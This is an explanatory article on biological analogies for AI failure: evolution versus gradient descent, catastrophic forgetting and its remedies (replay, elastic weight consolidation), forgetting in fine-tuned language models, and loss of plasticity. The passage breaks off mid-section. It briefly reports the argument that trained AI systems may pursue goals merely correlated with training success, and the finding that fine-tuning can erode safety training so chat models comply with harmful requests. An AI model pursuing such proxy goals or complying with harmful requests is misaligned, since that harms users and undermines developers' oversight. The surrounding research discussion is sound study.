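# Biological analogies for failure and robustness in AI systems

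## What a biological analogy claims and how to test it

A biological analogy in artificial intelligence (AI) compares the way an AI system fails or withstands failure to something that happens to living things. Researchers write that a network forgets or ages, that models trained on one another's output become inbred, or that attackers and defenders are in an arms race. Much of this is only vocabulary, but some of the comparisons have led to experiments, and in a few cases biologists and engineers use the same equation.

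The approach still has advocates. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) argue that designers of robust AI should borrow from living tissue in general as well as from brains. One of their examples is a tadpole with eyes on its tail. The optic nerves from those eyes run to the spinal cord rather than directly to the brain, yet the animal can learn from what it sees, without further mutation and selection to adapt it to such a body. They ask why synthetic systems do not yet solve problems this flexibly.

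### Neural networks, training and use

A neural network is a program that turns an input (such as a photograph or a sentence) into an output (such as a label or the next word) by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called its weight. The weights, which nobody sets by hand, together store what the network has learned, and large networks have billions of them.

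Training sets them. It starts from a measure of error, the loss, written L(w) for a network with weights w. For every weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. That list of slopes is the gradient, ∇L. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a short way downhill:

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

The factor η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The computer repeats the step many thousands of times, usually on a small random batch of examples each time, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The rule doesn't account for future steps or protect the results of earlier ones, so training on a new task can wipe out an old skill (catastrophic forgetting).

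In reinforcement learning, the system gets a score, called the reward, for what it does, rather than right answers to copy. It might earn reward by winning a game, writing a program that passes its tests, or getting a human rater's approval. Training makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely. Developers often combine training methods in stages. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, then turns it into an assistant or a specialist.

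After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, and failures often begin at this stage. Training lowers error on the training examples but doesn't guarantee low error on others. A model that has overfitted does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones of the same kind. Under distribution shift, the new data are of a different kind, as when a program that learned to read X-rays from one hospital's scanner is given images from another's. People can also cause errors deliberately with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong.

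### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that individuals with some traits leave more offspring than others. Those traits then spread. An organism's fitness is the number of offspring, or copies of its genes, that it is expected to contribute to later generations. Because fitness is an expected value, a very fit deer can still be killed by lightning. Fitness also depends on the environment. A thick coat raises it in the Arctic and lowers it in a desert.

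Programmers use the word "fitness" differently. In an evolutionary algorithm, a program that breeds candidate solutions to a problem, the programmer defines a fitness score that determines how many copies each candidate gets. Sinapayen (2021) points out in *Perspective* that fitness there is a cause, whereas in biology it is a consequence, the reproductive success itself. The loss in gradient descent is like the programmer's score because somebody chose it before training began, while nobody chose a score for the deer.

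### Known likenesses, known differences and the rest

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided an analogy into three parts. The positive analogy is the features two things are known to share, the negative analogy is the features in which they are known to differ, and the neutral analogy is the features nobody has yet checked. All of an analogy's predictive value lies in the neutral part. Hesse's example compares a gas to a collection of billiard balls. Gas molecules move and collide as the balls do, but they have no colour. Physicists did not at first know whether molecules also obey the mechanics of colliding balls, so that their impacts on the walls would account for the pressure of the gas, and they developed the kinetic theory of gases by investigating this question.

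Hesse also required that the features be causally connected. On the billiard table, speed and impact produce the push against the cushion, so it is reasonable to ask whether molecular speed and impact produce pressure. Colour does not affect the push, so the fact that molecules lack it does not weaken the comparison.

Arguments about AI must meet the same requirement. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the use of human evolution to forecast a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI ability that outruns earlier safety work. In an exchange under *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he explained his reasoning with two causal diagrams. One represents AI development in which nothing goes wrong, and the other, with a different structure, represents human evolution. Several of the same factors can appear in both, with the same values,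 and the evolutionary diagram will still produce the jump. Observing the jump in human history therefore gives no reason to change any value in the AI diagram. Applying the lesson of evolution to AI requires showing that the causal structures match, not just that some factors are shared.

### A shared name, a shared mechanism, shared mathematics

Biological analogies for AI vary in strength. The weakest borrow only a word, as when people say that caution is "in the DNA" of a chatbot. Such phrases are mostly harmless, though a borrowed word can bring assumptions with it. In *Darwin in the machine*, Nugen (2025) examines accounts that recast AI as a non-human species under evolutionary pressure, and criticises their biological wording for encouraging a view of AI systems as separate, autonomous individuals.

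An analogy is more useful when it rests on a shared mechanism, because the mechanism suggests an experiment. If an animal's brain keeps old memories by reactivating them, an engineer can store old training examples, mix them into new training and measure what the network retains. The engineer can't learn from the biology how many old examples are enough.

For that one needs shared mathematics, where the same equation describes both sides and quantities carry over. Mutation and gradient descent provide a small case. Take a network with weights w, make many copies and add to each a random mutation ε, with mean zero and variance σ² in every weight, independently. Score each copy by how low its loss is, that is, by −L(w + ε). For small mutations L(w + ε) is close to L(w) + ε·∇L(w), so the average mutation, weighted by score, comes to

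E[−L(w + ε) ε] ≈ −σ² ∇L(w)

This is a step of gradient descent with learning rate σ². The derivation assumes tiny mutations, infinitely many copies and a score that does not depend on the other copies. Real populations are finite, their members compete with one another, and many reproduce sexually, which mixes their genes. Even under the derivation's assumptions, mutation and selection are less efficient than calculating the gradient, because testing a mutant gives only its score, while a gradient calculation gives the slope for every weight at once.

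### Four questions for any case

To find out how much a given comparison is worth, one can ask:

1. What causes the failure in the organism, and what causes it in the AI system?
2. What does the comparison predict that nobody knew already?
3. Has anyone tested that prediction?
4. Does the biological remedy work when engineers carry it over?

Two systems can succeed at the same task in very different ways, as Sinapayen observes of planes and birds, so shared success is weak evidence that they work alike. She proposes comparing failures instead, arguing that two systems that break down at different points are unlikely to work alike. For example, carefully chosen noise added to a photograph of her dog makes an image classifier misname it, while a person still sees a dog. She also cites a case of shared failure, in which a network trained only to predict the next frame of a video was sensitive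 to the same motion illusions that deceive people and treated ordinary images as ordinary. This is some evidence for a common cause, which Sinapayen takes to be prediction itself. However, systems with different mechanisms can still fail in the same way, so the test is better at ruling out a similarity than at proving one.

The question about remedies needs separate treatment because a remedy can succeed or fail for its own reasons. Aircraft builders did well when they copied birds' curved wings and badly when they copied the flapping. A borrowed remedy may also work for reasons unrelated to the biology.

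### Does comparing evolution with AI predict anything?

The question about new predictions caused a long argument on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss risks from AI. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (Soares, October 2023) used natural selection to argue that AI systems will come to care about things that were merely correlated with success in training. A commenter objected that evolution "does not grow minds, it grows hyperparameters for minds", and asked whether the comparison had any predictive power apart from predicting doom. Hyperparameters are the settings that developers fix before learning starts.

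One commenter under Soares's post answered that it predicts many facts so basic that people forget about them, and gave a list. Among the pairs were these:

| In evolution | In deep learning (networks with many layers) |
|---|---|
| A species adapts to one niche and has low fitness outside it | A model overfits its training set |
| The genetic changes within reach bear no relation to fitness, so fitness stops rising | Gradients vanish, and training has no slope to follow |
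| A species in a new environment loses structures that served it in the old one | A model trained on a second task loses what it used for the first |
| Mutation works best at a middling rate | So does the learning rate |
| Some chemical will poison almost any organism | Some adversarial example will fool almost any model |
| Resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary ones when no antibiotic is present | Models trained to resist attack usually perform worse overall |

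A commenter who writes as 1a3orn replied that evolution would be a better guide than a car or a rock for somebody who knew nothing about deep learning. But a little knowledge of deep learning, 1a3orn argued, "screens off" the analogy. Once one knows the relevant facts D about deep learning, adding the analogy A does not change the probability of a result X, so P(X | D, A) = P(X | D). Overfitting illustrates this. Statisticians relate it to the amount and variety of data, and can measure it by testing a model on examples held back from training. Someone who knows this learns nothing more about overfitting from the thought that a koala would do badly outside a eucalyptus forest.

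1a3orn also complained that everything on the list was common knowledge in machine learning before anyone matched it with biology, and that fitting known facts is weak evidence that a comparison can predict unknown ones. This seems right, and the list has a further weakness in that it records only matches that seemed to work. One match arguably failed during the exchange. The list had paired "grokking", in which a network's behaviour changes abruptly after long training, with punctuated equilibrium, the pattern of long stasis and rapid change in the fossil record. 1a3orn objected that evolution speeds up because its task changes, whereas grokking happens on a task that stays the same. The commenter then moved the pair down among the more tenuous ones.

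The argument over learning rates shows how easily people can find a biological parallel for a training practice. 1a3orn noted that engineers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, and saw no counterpart in evolution. The reply was that more complex organisms have lower mutation rates per nucleotide and longer generations, so someone clever could have predicted that learning rates should fall. This biology is doubtful, because the human mutation rate per nucleotide per generation is tens of times higher than that of the bacterium *E. coli*. If engineers had found that learning rates should rise during training, someone could have cited that figure to explain it.

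Writers can also choose what corresponds to what. The list matches the evolution of a genome with the training of a network. The objection about hyperparameters matches evolution with the developers' choice of settings, and training with an animal's lifetime of learning. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) treats all the algorithms in the field as the evolving population, which changes by cultural evolution, and training as the counterpart of an organism's development. In a May 2023 forum discussion, *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, a commenter named faul_sname preferred the analogy of a single *E. coli* swimming. The bacterium alternates straight runs with random tumbles and delays the next tumble while conditions are improving, so it drifts towards higher concentrations of food. With four mappings to choose from, it is easy to find one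 that matches some known fact.

One defender of the comparison accepted that detailed knowledge can make the analogy redundant, but doubted that anyone has enough of it yet, particularly about systems that do not exist. That is a reasonable point about forecasts, but without that knowledge we also can't check them. The same commenter recalled that the comparison was originally meant only to show that selecting hard for a result need not produce a creature that wants it. A single example is enough to show that this is possible, but Pope's demand for matching causes applies to claims about how likely it is in AI.

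Others argued on mathematical grounds that mutation with selection is equivalent to SGD in the limit of small steps, which is roughly what the equation above expresses. A sceptic in the thread granted only that both are local searches with some randomness. The equation supports slightly more, that the two move in the same direction on average, but it doesn't show what kind of creature or network the search will find. 1a3orn saw a large difference there, because one mutation can easily set off millions of successive steps of bodily development, whereas the networks of 2023 had to produce each output in a short, fixed number of steps, which favours other kinds of solution. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer have since loosened that limit.

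1a3orn preferred analogies to the brain. Neuroscience had inspired convolutional networks, which process images somewhat as the visual cortex does, and experience replay had a counterpart in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. 1a3orn knew of no case in which evolution had done as much for deep learning. Population-based training, which another commenter mentions, is probably one. It is modelled on selection and trains many networks side by side, copies the better ones and varies their settings. The commenter who had drawn up the list replied that the test was unfair. They argued that researchers can publish a new network design but not a general fact, so evolution might be good for prediction and still rarely appear in the engineering literature.

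A comment on *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines* makes a more specific argument for comparing networks to brains. Researchers can translate some concepts between brain scans and the inner layers of a language model with a simple linear function, and the commenter thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would find such a correspondence between a network and the history of an ecosystem. This similarity is between brains and networks that have already learned, however, and the commenter held that the two learn differently, because living neurons could hardly carry out backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient. 1a3orn thought that brains probably do something equivalent.

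## Forgetting: new learning that overwrites old

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add. They trained it on the seventeen single-digit sums that contain a one, such as 1 + 1 and 6 + 1, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it only on the seventeen sums that contain a two. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, the network's score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first five learning trials on the twos. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of the old sums right. Its performance dropped at first even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

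McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, though most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. Roger Ratcliff found the same effect in 1990, in networks of several sizes and on other memory tasks. Specialists already knew that new training disturbed old knowledge in such networks, but they had usually described the problem as mild or easy to avoid.

People also lose old material when they learn new material, though more slowly than networks do. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn a list of paired items, then a second list that paired the same cues with new items. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) compares the two results. When the volunteers' scores on the second list had levelled off, they could still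 recall more than half of the first. The network lost practically all of the first list before it got a single item on the second list right.

### Why training on the new task does the damage

Forgetting happens because both tasks use the same weights. It can happen in a network with only two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and both weights start at zero. In task A, the inputs are (1, 1) and the right answer is 1. In task B, the inputs are (1, 0) and the right answer is 0.

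1. During training on A, the error depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, so gradient descent raises both weights equally. They stop at 0.5 each, and the output is 1, as it should be.
2. Training then switches to B. The output is now w₁ alone, which is 0.5 and should be 0. Gradient descent lowers w₁ to 0. It leaves w₂ at 0.5, because the second input is off and w₂ has no effect on the error.
3. On a return to A, the output is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. Half of what the network had learned is gone.

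The weights (0, 1) would have solved both tasks. Training on B alone does not find them, since every value of w₂ works equally well for B. If training alternates between the two tasks, each drop in w₁ causes an error on A, and the next example of A raises the weights again. The weights end close to (0, 1).

The same thing happens with billions of weights. One step of gradient descent on task B, with learning rate η, changes the loss on task A by approximately

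ΔL_A ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

If the gradients of A and B point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and a step on B helps both tasks. If they point in opposing directions, the step raises the loss on A. Just after training on A, A's gradient is close to zero, so the first small steps on B do little harm. As the weights move away, A's gradient grows and starts to conflict with B's, but the update on B includes no term to correct for this. The loss on A can also rise very steeply. French describes "weight cliffs", where even a small change in the weights ruins earlier learning.

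A network that does badly on tests of old material has sometimes kept part of what it learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn the old material and found that it often needed very little retraining, so some of the old knowledge must have survived in the weights. Later researchers found cases in which relearning was slower.

The obvious remedy is to give each task its own weights, and most early attempts worked towards this. French changed the learning rule so that only a few units responded strongly to each input, which reduced the overlap between old and new learning. This also made the network generalise less well, because a network can apply what it has learned about robins to sparrows only if the two use many of the same weights. A system has to be open to new input without letting that input disrupt what it already knows, which researchers call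 the stability–plasticity problem.

### A fast memory and a slow one

McClelland and colleagues asked how the mammalian brain copes with the problem, and began with patients who had amnesia. The best known, H.M., had lost large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain in an operation. Afterwards his memory for new events was severely impaired, and he had also lost many memories from the weeks and months before the surgery. His intellect and older memories seemed intact. In some severe cases of this kind, the memory loss reaches back fifteen years or more.

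Animal experiments showed that this was not ordinary fading. When experimenters damaged the hippocampus of rats within a day of learning, the rats performed at chance when tested. Rats that received the same damage longer after learning remembered much better. Fading would produce the reverse, because older memories would be weaker, so something about the memory must have changed after learning.

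In the theory of complementary learning systems, the brain has two kinds of memory that work together. The hippocampus stores an event quickly, using a small set of active neurons, so even similar events share few of them. The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, stores knowledge in overlapping patterns and changes only slightly with each experience. Later, for example during sleep, the hippocampus replays the event, and the neocortex adjusts a little more. These replays are mixed in with other experiences. After enough replays, the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

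Researchers tested the benefit of mixing new facts with old ones on a network that had learned about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. When they presented the penguin facts repeatedly on their own, the network learned them quickly but began to answer that all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, could swim but not fly. Its answers about other birds became much worse. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, learning took far longer, but the network eventually learned the new facts with hardly any damage to what it had learned before.

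Slow learning also gives a better picture of the world as a whole. Suppose a weight w tracks the average of some quantity x, and each new experience changes it by

Δw = ε(x − w)

where ε is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If ε is 1, the weight simply copies the latest experience. If ε is small, an experience that happened k steps ago still counts with a weight of ε(1 − ε)ᵏ, so w is a running average over many experiences and chance variations mostly cancel. A single learning rate can't serve both purposes. An animal that has met a lion at a watering hole needs to remember the place after one visit, but it should not revise everything it knows about watering holes.

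In this case, the failure of artificial networks helped to explain the brain before anyone applied the explanation to engineering. The theory has since gained experimental support. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) describes a study in which researchers blocked part of the output of the hippocampus in mice after a learning session. This reduced the bursts of activity that accompany replay, and the mice consolidated the memory less well.

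In another experiment, rats spent several weeks learning where in an arena to find six flavours of food. They then learned two new flavours and places from a single exposure each, and still remembered them after surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later. The new memories had stopped depending on the hippocampus much sooner than the original theory allowed. Simulations with the same kind of network as in the penguin experiment suggested that this was possible because the new information fit what the rats already knew. The network quickly learned about a new bird that flies, which was consistent with what it had already learned, without harming old knowledge. It still needed slow, mixed training to learn about a new bird that swims and can't fly. Kumaran and colleagues therefore argue that learning needs to be slow only when new information conflicts with what the cortex already holds.

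### Replay in machine learning

Engineers can mix stored examples into new training, or have a model generate imitations if the old examples are no longer available. A two-part network built in 1997 followed the theory closely. One part learned new patterns, while the other stored old ones and sent back approximations of them for rehearsal. More recent systems create these approximations with generative models, which can produce realistic images or text.

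The best-known success is the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play many Atari video games at human level by reinforcement learning. As it played, it stored its recent experiences in a buffer and trained on random samples of them. Kumaran and colleagues report that without the buffer, the program reached at best about 30% of its usual performance. Sampling surprising experiences more often improved results further. They compare this with the way reward and novelty influence replay in the hippocampus.

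This is good evidence that replay helps, but weaker evidence that the theory of the brain led to it. Long-Ji Lin described experience replay in 1992, before the paper by McClelland and colleagues. DQN's buffer also served a somewhat different purpose. Successive moments in a video game are very similar, and training on them in order makes learning unstable, so shuffling experience helped even within one game. Keeping the skills of one game while learning another is a harder test.

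The usual objection to replay is storage. Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, argues that replay only works around forgetting, because a system that keeps learning must keep more and more data, and each old item gets a smaller share of the training. This is a serious difficulty for a robot meant to learn throughout a long working life, but it matters less to a company that already holds its training data and can mix some of it into the next run.

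### Protecting the weights that matter

Another remedy, which needs no stored examples, was inspired by synapses, the connections between neurons. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses strengthen, and the spines on the receiving neurons grow larger. The enlarged spines persist while the mouse learns other things, and it can still perform the skill months later. When experimenters selectively erased these spines, the mice lost the corresponding skill. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) concluded that the cortex protects old skills by making some synapses harder to change, and looked for a way to do the same to a network's weights.

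They called their method elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After training on task A, the developer trains on task B with a modified loss:

L(w) = L_B(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (wᵢ − w_old,ᵢ)²

- L_B(w) is the ordinary loss on task B.
- wᵢ is the present value of weight number i, and w_old,ᵢ is its value at the end of training on A. The sum Σᵢ runs over all the weights.
- Fᵢ is the importance of that weight for task A.
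- λ, which the developer chooses, sets how much the old task counts against the new one.

The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, and a larger Fᵢ makes the spring stiffer. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, is the squared slope of the log-probability of the network's answers with respect to the weight, averaged over examples from A. Near a minimum of the loss, Fᵢ equals the loss's curvature, so a small change to a weight with a high Fᵢ makes the network much worse at task A.

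Suppose that two weights both ended task A at 1, and that task B would be best served by a value of 3 for each. Let the loss on B be ½(w − 3)² per weight, and let λ be 1. The first weight is important, with F = 9. The second matters little, with F = 0.25. Moving a weight all the way to 3 would incur a penalty of ½ × 9 × 2² = 18 for the first and ½ × 0.25 × 2² = 0.5 for the second. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives the value at which each weight settles:

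w = (3 + F) / (1 + F)

The important weight has moved to 1.2, a tenth of the way to its new target, and the unimportant one has moved to 2.6, four fifths of the way.

The formula itself comes from probability theory. By Bayes' rule, and assuming that the data for the two tasks are independent,

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) + constant

The left side measures how probable the weights are given both datasets. On the right, log p(B | w) is minus the loss on B, and log p(w | A) contains all the information A provides about the weights. Nobody can calculate that second term exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value and narrower where F is larger, which produces the quadratic penalty.

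EWC simplifies by treating the weights separately, which can produce wrong answers. The two-weight network from earlier ended task A at (0.5, 0.5), with both weights equally important for A. With λ = 1, EWC settles at w₁ = 0.25 and leaves w₂ at 0.5, so the network answers 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, both wrong. The penalty has no term to reflect that raising w₂ would make up for lowering w₁. This may do less harm in a large network, because many different settings of the weights perform equally well and one that suits B probably lies close to the old one.

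The first tests used images of handwritten digits. For each new task, the researchers shuffled the pixels of every image in the same random way, so the network had to relearn how to recognize the digits. With ordinary gradient descent, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing every weight equally preserved the first task much better but left too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025) replicated the test with shuffled digits and with rotated digits. It also found that networks trained with EWC forgot much less than those trained without it, though they learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

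Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained a program on random sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. The program earned one point for each game it played at human level or better, for a maximum of 10. Its total stayed below 1 without EWC, but with EWC it learned to play several of the games. Besides EWC, it relied on a module that recognised the current game, a separate replay buffer for each game it recognised and a few weights reserved for each game.

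Kirkpatrick and colleagues got the idea of protecting individual connections from the mouse experiments, and it worked. The formula for how strongly to protect each connection came from statistics, and there is no evidence that a synapse calculates anything like F. Erden objects that methods of this type depend on clear boundaries between tasks, which an animal rarely gets.

### People and networks on the same tasks

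*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the field, says that people are excellent continual learners and that deep networks almost completely lack the ability. Direct comparisons of the two give more complicated results.

In 2018 Timo Flesch and colleagues published an experiment in which people decided whether to accept or reject drawings of trees for two gardens. In one garden only the number of branches mattered, and in the other only the density of leaves. Some people practised in blocks, one garden at a time, while others practised with the two gardens mixed at random. On a later test that mixed the gardens, those who had practised in blocks did better, even though the test resembled the other group's practice. A standard neural network, by contrast, needs mixed practice, because training on the second garden alone overwrites what it learned about the first.

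*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* re-analysed these data. The people trained in blocks placed the boundary in each garden more accurately, and the irrelevant feature affected them less. The study then tried to reproduce the human errors with two changes to a network. The first made the signal for the current garden "sluggish", so that traces of earlier trials lingered, which would make constant switching confusing. The second added a learning step modelled on the strengthening of connections between neurons that are active together. This step was meant to tie each garden to its own set of units, so that learning about one would not disturb what had been learned about the other.

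*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* describes another experiment, which used stories. Volunteers recruited online read 200 stories one sentence at a time and repeatedly chose which of two events would come next. Each story followed one of two patterns, indicated by the place named at the start, such as the Jungle Brew House, but nobody told the volunteers this. People did better with blocked training, whereas models that kept a single shared store of knowledge failed with it and scored almost perfectly with mixed training.

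These results suggest that mixed practice is not the brain's only way of avoiding interference. Replay may well mix old memories with new ones in the background, but people also seem to recognize that they are dealing with two separate situations, and long blocks make that easier to notice. A network that only adjusts shared weights has no comparable way to keep the two situations separate.

The pattern of interference can nevertheless be similar. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference during continual learning* (2025), Eleanor Holton and colleagues had people and simple networks learn one task, then a second, and then return to the first. They varied how similar the rules of the two tasks were. When the rules were similar, both people and networks learned the second task faster, but they also more often applied the second rule by mistake when they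 returned to the first task. When the rules were very different, the first task helped less, and the second interfered less. Some people reused the first rule heavily and had more interference later, while others kept the tasks apart and benefited less from the first. Holton and colleagues reproduced both types by changing how they set the networks' initial weights.

The last result is more informative about a shared mechanism than the fact that people forget less. It suggests that reusing old knowledge speeds up new learning but also exposes the old knowledge to change. It also suggests that avoiding all interference would be a poor engineering goal, since the simplest way to do so is to share nothing between tasks, which would give up the faster learning.

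### Forgetting in large language models

A language model starts fine-tuning with far more knowledge than McCloskey and Cohen's adding network had, and early work gave some reason to expect this to help. McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared when they first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain and then taught it new examples from that domain. The new examples resembled the old ones, so learning them required little overwriting.

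Language models still forget when they are fine-tuned, though the amount varies too much to give a single figure. A model fine-tuned briefly on text like its original data may lose almost nothing, while long training on a narrow task at a high learning rate can do obvious damage. The training method also affects how much is lost. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, usually taught the new subject better. LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged, kept more of the model's other abilities, so choosing between the two methods involves the same trade-off between stability and plasticity.

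Reinforcement learning appears to do less damage than supervised training, where the model learns to copy answers supplied by somebody else. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared the two in *RL's Razor* (2025). Among models that had reached the same performance on a new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had lost less of their earlier ability. The amount of forgetting was closely related to how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two probability distributions p and q over possible answers y is

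D(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

It is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they separate.

The proposed explanation is that a task usually has many acceptable solutions, some much closer than others to what the model already does. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so it tends to reach a nearby solution. A supervised data set may contain answers the model would rarely give, and copying them moves it further from its original behaviour. In a small test case, the researchers made supervised answers as close as possible to that behaviour. Training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage seems to come from staying close rather than from reward. EWC uses a related idea, but it limits how far the weights move, whereas the distance here is between answers.

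*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, another 2025 paper, weakens the contrast. Jiacheng Lin and colleagues found that a lower learning rate greatly reduced the harm from supervised fine-tuning while keeping about the same gain on the target subject. A comparison between the two methods is therefore fair only if each has a well-chosen learning rate. Fine-tuning can also erode safety training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on even harmless data can make a chat model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

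### Where the word misleads

In everyday use, "forgetting" suggests a memory that fades because nobody uses it. Erden objects to the term "catastrophic forgetting" for this reason and prefers "destructive adaptation", since training on the new task actively destroys the old knowledge. A model with frozen weights forgets nothing, however long it goes without a question on some subject, so developers don't have to refresh it regularly to preserve its knowledge. A chatbot that loses track of the start of a long conversation has a different problem, because that text has usually dropped out of its input and was never in its weights.

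Erden's distinction is less sharp in biology. Interference from new learning is one cause of human forgetting, as the paired lists showed, and it can be severe in animals. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after a signal, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 again. They were no quicker to learn the 40-second interval the second time, which suggests that the 8-second training had erased it. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch rapidly between them. This closely matches the behaviour of a simple network, though the erasure is inferred from how quickly the rats relearned.

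Forgetting can also be useful to an animal. Someone looking for a parked car is better off without a vivid memory of every place they have ever parked. Developers may likewise want a model to replace an outdated fact, but gradient descent changes the weights to lower the loss on the new data, regardless of whether the knowledge it overwrites is still useful. The model can therefore lose a skill the developers still need along with the outdated fact.

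The largest practical difference is that developers can undo the damage, whereas H.M.'s doctors could not. Developers can restore a copy of the weights saved before fine-tuning, or retrain on all the old and new data together. For a language model, then, catastrophic forgetting mostly means extra computing, data and testing, provided that somebody notices the loss before deleting the old version. The problem is harder for a system that has to learn continually while in use, with no time for full retraining and no complete record of what it has seen. Such a system may also gradually lose its ability to learn anything new (loss of plasticity), which replaying old examples does not necessarily prevent.

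## Ageing: three different kinds of decline

People use the word "ageing" for at least three different problems in AI. A network that keeps training can gradually lose its ability to learn. A model that has stopped training can become less accurate as the world changes. And old chatbots do worse than new ones on some tests. Only the first resembles biological ageing, which is a decline inside an individual, whose body works less well and whose risk of dying rises as time passes.

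### Why organisms age

An animal that stayed young would have more time to reproduce, so it is not obvious why natural selection allows ageing. Wear and tear is only part of the answer, because bodies can repair themselves and some do it much better than others. A mouse lives for about three years, while some bats of similar size live for more than thirty.

The biologist Peter Medawar proposed the basis of the modern explanation in 1952. Even animals that never aged would die of accidents, predators and infections, so fewer of them would be alive at each later age, and selection would have little effect on anything that happened to them then. Suppose an animal survives each year with probability s, whatever its age, and has offspring at a constant rate from birth. The share of its expected lifetime offspring that it has after age x is

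sˣ

If s is 0.8, about 33% of its offspring come after age 5 but only 1.2% after age 20. Natural selection therefore quickly removes a mutation that kills every carrier at 5, but one that kills at 20 barely reduces the number of offspring, so such mutations can accumulate. Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, usually begins in middle age, when many carriers have already had children.

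In 1957 George Williams added that selection can favour a gene that is harmful late in life if it is also beneficial early on. In the example above, a mutation that raises the number of offspring by 2% until age 20 and then kills its carrier would spread, because the gain of almost 2% is larger than the loss of 1.2%. Williams imagined a gene that helps bones harden in youth but also hardens the arteries later in life.

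According to Tom Kirkwood's 1977 "disposable soma" theory, repairing the body uses energy that an animal could put into growth or reproduction. Selection therefore favours only enough repair to keep the body in good condition for as long as the animal is likely to survive in the wild.

Experiments and field studies support these ideas. Michael Rose bred fruit flies only from parents that could still reproduce when old, and after several generations the flies lived longer but laid fewer eggs when young. Steven Austad found that opossums on an island with few predators aged more slowly than those on the mainland.

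### Networks that stop learning

A network that has lost plasticity learns new tasks poorly, whether or not it has forgotten the old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on a long series of small tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The researchers trained the network on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then tested it on 200 new ones. For the next pair, they kept all the network's weights except those leading to its two output units, which they set to zero. Each test covered only the current pair, and later pairs were on average no harder than earlier ones, so falling scores meant that the network had become worse at learning.

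On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they performed about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), reports a fall in accuracy from 89% to 77%. The learning rate affected when the decline began, but accuracy declined at every rate tested.

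A second experiment used a larger network and a different set of images. The researchers added new classes five at a time, up to 100, while still training on the old ones. At each stage they trained a fresh network on the same images for comparison. The older network did better at first because it could build on its earlier training, but it fell behind after 40 classes and ended with accuracy 5% lower.

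The decline can also occur when the task never changes. When a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning, its performance rose for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. The floor and the rewards stayed the same, but the robot's behaviour kept changing, and so did the data it learned from.

To find out why, Dohare and colleagues examined networks trained on a series of up to 800 shuffled-digit tasks like those in the EWC experiments. Three things changed as the networks lost plasticity.

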